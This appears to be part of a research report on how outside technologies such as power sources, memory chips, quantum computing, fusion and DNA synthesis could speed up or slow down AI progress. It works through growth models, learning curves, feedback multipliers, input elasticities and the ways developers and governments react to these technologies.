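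There is little evidence of such a strong response. Douglas and Verstyuk found that America's stock of computing power grew almost entirely because computing became cheaper, while investment changed much less. That suggests computing buyers overall kept their budgets fairly steady as prices fell. Spending on AI has grown far faster, but probably because AI became more useful, so a shock to chip prices wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. If chip factories are already selling everything they can make, extra demand mostly raises prices.

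GATE is a poor guide to how much investment would respond. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, when OpenAI's plan to build $500 billion of data centres, the Stargate project, seemed enormous. The planner would spend so much to reach full automation sooner because it could take over work for which people earn about $50 trillion a year. In the default run, the world economy also grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

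In one version of the model, a more cautious planner undervalued the wider benefits of research and gave a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Its initial AI spending fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was actually spending. The post that introduced the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), advises against treating the results as precise predictions, and *Epoch impact report 2025* (2025) lists fitting the model to real-world data as further work. GATE's equations are useful for working out the direction of a response, but because its planner already spends trillions, the model can't show how today's companies would react to a cheaper chip.

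Investment could amplify a shock much more once AI can replace most human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply the same research law to the productivity of the whole economy. In their model, output equals productivity times capital raised to the power β, and capital includes the computers that do people's work. If

λ/φ + β > 1

then reinvested output produces a more than proportional increase in output, and growth accelerates. They take 0.32 as λ/φ for American productivity, so any β above 0.68 is enough.

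Under those conditions, the lead in output from a shock would widen every year, but the time saved wouldn't necessarily grow. If spending depends only on how advanced the technology is, and not on the date, a shock moves the economy to a later point on the same path, so it reaches every later stage the same number of months earlier. If spending depends on the date instead, the shock's benefit fades, because a world without the shock gets the same research budgets and can catch up.

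### Davidson's model and the AI Futures model

Much of GATE's account of automation comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of people's work to doing all of it. His answer depended heavily on the "FLOP gap", the difference in the effective compute needed to train AI for those two stages.

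Using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, he also estimated that each doubling of hardware research effort eventually led to roughly five doublings of performance per dollar. GATE uses a similar figure but accounts for the way doubling a research budget doesn't double the amount of useful research.

In Davidson's model, the user rather than a planner sets how fast spending on AI grows, and a higher growth rate takes over once AI is capable enough to "wake up" investors. An outside shock that pushed AI past that threshold six months early would also start the surge in investment six months early, even if the shock's direct benefit later faded.

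*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) focuses on how AI affects AI research. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost all intellectual work. The December 2025 version puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model.

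| Model | What responds inside the model | What comes from outside | Where an outside shock fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Spending, hardware, software and world output | Population and productivity outside AI | Efficiency, θ or the cost of expansion |
| Davidson, 2023 | Hardware and software progress, as AI takes over research | Growth rates of spending before and after investors wake up | Hardware or software efficiency |
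| AI Futures, 2025 | Software progress, as AI takes over coding and then research | Supply of computing power and human researchers | The path of computing power |

In the AI Futures model, a user could represent a new energy source by raising the amount of computing power assumed for future years. Software research would respond, since it needs computing power for experiments, but investors and chip designers wouldn't. The model would therefore leave out some of the effect of a shock that changed how much money AI attracted.

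### What happens to algorithms when compute slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how slower growth in computing power would affect AI agents. It measures their progress by time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

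Over roughly the same period, the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve according to nearly the same law as in GATE, but with the computing power available for experiments in place of research spending.

Slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and with fewer chips they can run fewer or smaller tests. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute for both training and experiments grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon eventually grow half as fast too.

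Suppose growth in raw compute slows from 5x a year to 2.2x, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms still improved 3x a year, AI would be 11 months behind its old path after three years. If algorithms slowed in proportion, it would be 18 months behind. In the second case, a new power source that prevented the slowdown would avoid 7 more months of delay than its effect on the number of chips suggests.

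To forecast delays, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They compared the result with a continuation of the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay from the compute slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

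The slowdown delays harder milestones more because AI reaches the easier ones before much of the slowdown has happened. The delays also get longer if extra training compute has diminishing returns. In one such version, AI reaches 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, each doubling of compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. A single relationship of this form explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for some models being inefficiently sized for their training data. They don't consider this decisive because they tested only two families and the gains seemed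 to level off for the largest models.

The theory also leaves out researchers. Adding OpenAI's staff, which had grown 1.6x a year, changed the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

A more serious weakness is that the main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. If AI could choose experiments much better than people do, progress might continue despite a compute slowdown. Newer measurements also fit the theory less well. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though training compute hadn't sped up to match. Something besides compute growth seems to have contributed, so the exact dates deserve little confidence, but the argument that algorithms need experiments is more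 solid.

The same equations apply to shocks to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues note that when compute grows this fast, algorithmic progress returns halfway to its long-run path within months. The gain from an algorithm developed outside AI would fade at the same rate if the algorithm used up ideas that AI researchers would otherwise have found. A tenfold gain might then save ten months at first but only a few months by the following year.

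### Learning curves

AI can also change the outside technology by buying it. (It may do research on that technology too, which is a separate effect.) In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft became cheaper to build by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. Many manufactured goods have followed a similar learning curve:

cost = starting cost × (X / X₀)^(−b)

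Here X is the total produced so far, X₀ is the total at the start, and b determines how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling, which makes b about 0.32. Cost falls as workers get faster with practice, factories grow, and suppliers improve their equipment.

Demand from AI data centres would hardly change the price of solar panels, because the industry is already so large. Suppose the world has installed roughly 3,000 gigawatts of panels. Running 40 gigawatts of data centres mainly on solar power would take about 200 gigawatts of panels, adding about 7% to the total. Based on the learning curve, that would lower the price by about 2%. Battery prices would also hardly change, because carmakers already buy so many batteries.

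Small industries could benefit much more. If AI companies paid for enhanced geothermal power to grow from half a gigawatt to 40, total production would double more than six times. Costs would fall by 76% if each doubling cut them by 20%, or by about half if each doubling cut them by 10%. But not every technology gets cheaper with practice. American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, partly because designs and safety rules kept changing.

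It's also hard to tell how much of a learning curve comes from production. If an industry's total output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, the data would look the same if costs fell 7% a year regardless of production. Lower costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. If research elsewhere would have lowered the cost anyway, extra orders from AI companies would lower it by less than the curve implies.

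Even a steep learning curve would speed up AI only slightly by lowering its electricity costs. If electricity makes up 6–10% of the cost of computing, a 76% cut in the price of all AI's power would bring AI progress forward by 6 to 11 days at the trend rate. AI companies' early orders could matter more by paying for drilling crews and factories that shorten the wait for later projects.

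## Interactions that simple shock models leave out

Simple shock models usually treat an outside technology as a one-time shock to AI. They leave out that AI also helps people develop outside technologies and competes with them for money and engineers. The inputs to AI also depend on one another, so a shock to one input can affect AI progress much more or much less than that input's share of costs suggests.

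### What AI has done for outside technologies

AI has helped quantum computing the most. When a quantum computer checks its qubits for errors, it produces a pattern of error signals, and an ordinary program called a decoder infers which errors probably caused them. A superconducting machine produces a new pattern about every microsecond. If the decoder takes longer than that to process each pattern, they pile up and error correction fails.

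AlphaQubit, Google's first AI decoder, was accurate but too slow. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that on Google's hardware, enlarging the group of qubits reduced errors by a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with a strong conventional decoder. But AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds a round. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that its successor can keep up with groups of up to 241 physical qubits. In simulations at that size, about four rounds in a million ended in an error, whereas long calculations need fewer than one in ten billion. A slower version reached the required rate with larger groups, but it could keep up only with slower machines, which use trapped ions or neutral atoms.

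*Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues at Harvard, 2026) introduced a decoder called Cascade. In simulations of one efficient error-correcting code, Cascade made about 17 times fewer logical errors than a leading fast decoder. With a more common code, it reached an error rate of one in a billion using about 40% fewer physical qubits than the standard decoder needs. If the number of good qubits in a machine doubled every two years, that saving would make a given quantum computer possible about 16 months earlier. Cascade is still too slow for superconducting machines.

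AI has also improved quantum algorithms. The startup Oratomic's estimate that 10,000 atoms could break common encryption depends on packing many logical qubits into few atoms. The largest code in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, or about 3.6 atoms per logical qubit, though checking for errors and calculating take more atoms. Team member Robert Huang told Time (2026) that the key algorithms at first performed "about 1,000 times worse". He then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that uses language models to improve programs. The codes also depend on physicists' ability to move atoms around the array (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and the team built on other researchers' recent work.

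AI's contribution is easier to isolate in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google specified what a quantum program had to do, and teams of Gemini 4 agents searched for ways to do it with fewer resources. The agents also had to prove in Lean that each program worked and how many resources it used. A separate checker confirmed that they hadn't changed the problem to make it easier.

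The agents cut the resources needed, measured as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, 290-fold for arcsine, a function that many quantum algorithms use when loading numbers. They also cut them about 12-fold for a simulation of how fusion fuel absorbs energy, 8-fold for a problem in photochemistry and 2.5-fold for an enzyme that breaks down drugs.

The fusion simulation is still far beyond any planned machine. Each run needs 4,338 logical qubits and about 10^11 T gates, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. IBM's planned Starling should have about 200 logical qubits and perform 10^8 operations.

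In fusion, AI has helped control the plasma, the hot gas in which the reaction takes place. Seo, Kim and colleagues reported in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) that an AI controller at the DIII-D reactor in San Diego could predict a dangerous instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma to avoid it. But better plasma control doesn't solve a power plant's other problems, such as building walls that survive years of radiation and breeding its own fuel.

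Brain mapping has gained more, because tracing neurons through images was one of its largest costs. In 2018 Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google tested a neural network on images of a songbird's brain. The network followed a neuron's branches for an average of 1.1 millimetres before making a mistake, about ten times as far as earlier methods, and wrongly joined two neurons four times in 97 millimetres.

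AI seems to help most when a computer can check the answer, as it can for a decoder or a quantum program. It has helped less with steps that require people to build something and wait.

### How much the loop adds

If AI improves an outside technology and that technology improves AI, each gain leads to another. Suppose a 1% gain in AI makes the outside technology a% better, and a 1% gain in the outside technology makes AI b% better.

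Now let the outside technology improve by 1% for reasons of its own. AI gains b%. That makes the outside technology another a × b% better, which gives AI a further b × ab%, and so on. The total gain to AI is

b × (1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = b / (1 − ab)

The loop therefore multiplies the direct effect by 1/(1 − ab), provided that ab is below 1.

For a small change in the price of an input, b is about equal to the input's cost share. If electricity's share is 5% and a is 0.5, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.025), or 1.026. Free electricity would save about eight days directly, and the loop would add around five hours to that saving. The 0.5 is a guess, probably on the high side for power plants, but even a = 1 would give a multiplier of only 1.05.

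| Outside technology | a (assumed) | b | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Cheaper way to make AI chips | 0.5 | 0.44, chips' share of the cost of a final training run | 1.28 |
| Better training algorithm | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If ab is above 1, the gains grow with each round until something else limits them. For most technologies, ab is far below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier at Xerox. This was a feedback loop, but it faded almost at once because copying was such a small part of the work.

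Delays weaken the loop further. A better quantum algorithm might take ten years to lead to a chip that AI developers can buy, so only the direct effect would arrive in time to matter. Even a loop with ab = 2 can be slow. If each round takes five years, a 1% gain in effective compute leads to another 2% after five years and 4% after ten. The total of 7% equals nine days of progress at the trend rate of 15x a year. A loop inside AI research matters much more than one that runs through power plants or chip factories, because a better model can start helping with the next one in weeks.

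### Would advanced AI deliver these technologies within years?

The value of *a* may rise sharply once AI can do most of what human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably cause a "technology explosion", with a century of progress in under ten years.

By one estimate, the number of human researchers grows by about 4% each year, while the combined thinking capacity of AI systems grows by a factor of 25 or more. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort will therefore grow at close to AI's rate.

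To estimate what this would do, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a research law like the one in GATE:

growth of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The 0.75 reflects duplicated work when more people research at once, and the −2.4 reflects how ideas become harder to find. To make technology advance ten times as fast immediately, S has to rise by 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5x. To keep up that speed, S then has to grow 40% a year, ten times its usual growth rate, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade, for a total increase of about 620x.

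Their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing 5x a year after it matches human research effort, which compounds to about ten-million-fold over a decade. That far exceeds 620x and leaves a lot of room for error.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research requires laboratories, equipment and time-consuming experiments as well as thinking, so they raise the required growth to 10,000x, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousandfold. They expect AI to design better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually run others with robots. A lag of a few years before new ideas turned into technology would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

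Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that waiting a few years for new equipment only slightly lowers the growth their model predicts. But they consider energy, land and capital credible bottlenecks, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI might improve very quickly after it automates AI research, but questions the claim that enough brilliant AI workers could then build almost anything within a few years. Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light a year or two into the process. Epoch AI points out that almost no one has worked out how hard such technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers pick one technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate the time and resources the AI would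 need to build it.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example of this kind of work, and that example supports the optimists. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that it could double in size within weeks. So Epoch AI is raising an open question more than arguing that physical development will hold AI back.

In making the case for an explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields wouldn't prevent a century of progress, because the average can rise through mathematics, computer science and simulation. This is a fair point about technology as a whole, but it doesn't help predict when fusion plants will open. Suppose a technology is 15 years away, with nine years of thinking and six of building and testing. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the technology would still take six years. Quantum software could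 arrive almost immediately, while a child from a selected embryo would take as long to grow up as before.

An outside technology that arrives after AI has automated research comes too late to help AI reach that point. It could still speed up later AI progress, especially if power or chips are limiting it by then.

### Inputs that need each other

Whether unlimited thinking can make up for limited equipment depends on the elasticity of substitution. Take two inputs that matter equally, X₁ and X₂, each starting at 1, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

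Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If X₁ doubles, output rises to 2/(0.5 + 1), or 1.33. If X₁ becomes unlimited, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output rises only to 2. Losses have a proportionally larger effect than gains. Halving X₁ cuts output by a third, and losing 90% of it cuts output by 82%.

| Change in one input | Output, elasticity of 0.5 | Output, elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Becomes unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |
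| Halves | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Falls by 90% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The two columns are nearly the same for small shocks, which is why Hulten's theorem works there. The gap between them grows as the shock gets larger.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the correction in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so it takes up a larger share of spending. Each further unit lost then reduces output more than the one before. Multiplying the size of the shock by the average of the input's spending share before and after it gives a good approximation of the total effect on output.

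The main example is oil in the 1970s. Oil's share of world output rose from about 1.8% to 7.6% while supply fell about 13% short. Multiplying that shortfall by the starting share gives a loss of 0.23% of output, while using the average share of 4.7% gives 0.61%, almost three times as much.

For a helpful shock, the correction goes the other way. As an input gets cheaper, its share of costs shrinks, so each further improvement is worth less. This is why free electricity would speed up AI progress by days rather than months, even though losing electricity would stop that progress.

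The same arithmetic applies to the technology explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3, with an elasticity of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of physical inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth in physical inputs, unlimited thinking would multiply effective research effort by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Technology would advance about 2.5 times as fast (3.3^0.75), and a century of progress would take about 40 years.

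In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different model in which extra researchers become much less useful once they have done the work that can happen in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers then makes technology grow 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that counts as a tenfold speedup. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

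Nobody has measured the elasticity for research done by AI, and past research offers little guidance because thinking has never been abundant. The optimists' best reply is that AI could direct people and robots to build more laboratories, so physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly it could do that.

### The memory shortage

Memory chips show how a cheap input can become a serious limit on AI chip production. An AI chip keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The processor is useless without this memory, so the number of finished AI chips depends on whichever part is scarcer.

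Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the ordinary kind of working memory, and they make high-bandwidth memory in the same factories. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory. AI demand therefore used up the factories' capacity quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month, which news reports put at around 40% of the world's DRAM production.

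In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply larger, faster-growing customers. A month later the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55–60% in one quarter. Memory makers couldn't increase output quickly because new factories take years to build.

Suppose, for illustration, that memory makes up 10% of the cost of AI computing and a fifth of the memory supply disappears. Weighting the shortage by memory's cost share gives a 2% loss of computing, which would set AI back about four days if it applied to the world's whole stock of chips. But if every AI chip needed its full amount of memory and no other buyer could give any up, a fifth of new chips would go unbuilt. Once the whole stock was a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been, AI would be about 40 days behind.

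The actual effect was probably nearer the low end, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and laptops, much as chipmakers outbid laboratories for helium. They paid higher prices instead. If the price of memory rose to 2.25 times its old level, memory's share of the budget would double to 20% and the same budget would buy 11% less computing, a setback of 16 days. Developers can also save memory, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits, but only up to a point.

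The shortage also limits what other shocks can do. If a new material doubled the speed of processors, a language model would hardly generate text any faster until memory got faster too, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

### Competition for money and engineers

AI can slow an outside technology by taking the resources it needs, which makes *a* less than zero in the loop formula. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.976, so the loop slightly reduces the original gain.

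Far more money goes into AI than into fusion or quantum computing. The largest cloud companies have committed roughly $650 billion to American AI infrastructure for 2026. Investors had put about $9.8 billion into fusion companies in total by mid-2025, according to the Fusion Industry Association, which equals about six days of that AI spending. Hindustan Times reports that the American government invested $2 billion in quantum laboratories in May 2026, which equals about 27 hours of it.

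AI could easily crowd out investment in fusion or quantum computing, but neither field could draw away enough money to slow AI. If investors who had planned to back a fusion company bought shares in a chipmaker instead, they might delay fusion by years but would barely speed up AI.

But AI companies also pay for outside technologies. Google and Nvidia both invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2025, and Microsoft had already agreed to buy power from Helion. Hindustan Times concludes that cooperation seems to be the better strategy for AI and quantum companies. The two industries hardly compete for electricity, since IBM's quantum computers use megawatts while the largest AI sites use gigawatts.

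Competition for people may do more damage than competition for money, because training a physicist takes much longer than raising funds. Chad Edwards left quantum computing for an AI company, and others with his skills can earn far more in AI than in a fusion laboratory. The harm to the outside fields is hard to estimate. If AI tools make the remaining physicists twice as productive, a field could lose a third of its staff and still do more research than before.

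### Shocks that arrive together

Forecasters who treat each shock as independent miss common causes, such as AI itself. The same language models can improve decoders and quantum programs, search for chip materials and trace neurons, so progress in several outside fields may speed up at once.

AI and quantum computing already interact in encryption. *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reports that Claude's theoretical attack on two of the newest encryption standards would need a quantum computer. AI is therefore finding new uses for machines that it is also helping to design. A forecast that treated "quantum computers arrive early" and "the new encryption turns out weaker than expected" as independent would underestimate the chance of both happening.

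Suppose two technologies each have a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of both arriving is 4%. Now suppose that AI is equally likely to help research a lot or very little, and that each technology has a 35% chance of arriving in the first case and 5% in the second. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of both arriving rises to 6.25%.

This matters more when the technologies depend on each other. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling either input alone raises output by 33%, but doubling both raises it by 100%. Adding up the separate gains gives only 67%.

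Harmful shocks can share a cause too. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised the prices of gas and helium at the same time and threatened to raise interest rates. A war over Taiwan would stop most production of AI chips and could also disrupt shipping from South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory chips.

If AI is the common cause, the outside breakthroughs also tend to come late. A forecast with a constant hazard rate spreads them evenly over the years before an AI milestone. But if AI triples the rate only in the last two years before the milestone, the extra breakthroughs have less than two years to help. A new power source or chip material takes longer than that to install, but a new algorithm might not, so this kind of acceleration favours software over physical technologies.

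### How developers and governments react

An outside technology can slow AI progress without changing any of AI's inputs if it makes a given AI model more dangerous. Cheaper DNA synthesis is the clearest example.

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and some now make their own with benchtop machines. This is very useful for medicine, but it could also help someone make a dangerous virus, which would require both workable instructions and the DNA.

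Suppose a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of getting workable instructions alone, a 20% chance with an AI model's help, and a 10% chance of obtaining the DNA. The model raises the chance of having both from 1% to 2%. If cheaper synthesis raises the chance of obtaining the DNA to 30%, the same model raises the chance of having both from 3% to 6%, so it adds three percentage points instead of one. Safeguards would have to block two thirds of the model's help to bring its contribution back to one point. These numbers are illustrative, and a real attack would involve other difficult steps.

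AI developers have written this link into their own rules. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Both companies called these steps precautionary, and both were applying the same levels to new models in February 2026.

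These thresholds depend on what a person could do with the model's help, so they also depend on what else that person can buy. A model that was safely below a threshold when DNA was expensive and hard to obtain might cross it once a cheap benchtop machine can make long sequences.

The extra computation that the safeguards directly require looks manageable. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run its model. If that increase applied to all of a developer's computing, it would set progress back by 29 days, but it applies only to running models for customers, so the real setback would be smaller. About a year later Anthropic described a newer version that added roughly 1%, which by the same calculation would set progress back by a little over a day.

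Safeguards can also sit outside the AI model. DNA companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, although AI has made this harder too. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. If governments required such screening for every DNA company and benchtop machine, cheaper synthesis would add less to the danger from AI models.

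Governments have already reacted to linked shocks in encryption. The National Security Agency called for faster upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Cybersecurity agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The agencies told companies to change their encryption before any damage was visible, and did not restrict AI.

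A reaction to a real disaster could be much harsher. If a biological attack led governments to halt frontier training for six months, AI progress could be delayed by up to six months, more than twenty times what free electricity would save. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because holding AI back everywhere would take lasting global coordination while training kept getting cheaper and the rewards for ignoring the limits grew. A short halt in the few countries with frontier developers would need much less agreement; in Texas, a single order from the governor stopped data centres from being connected.
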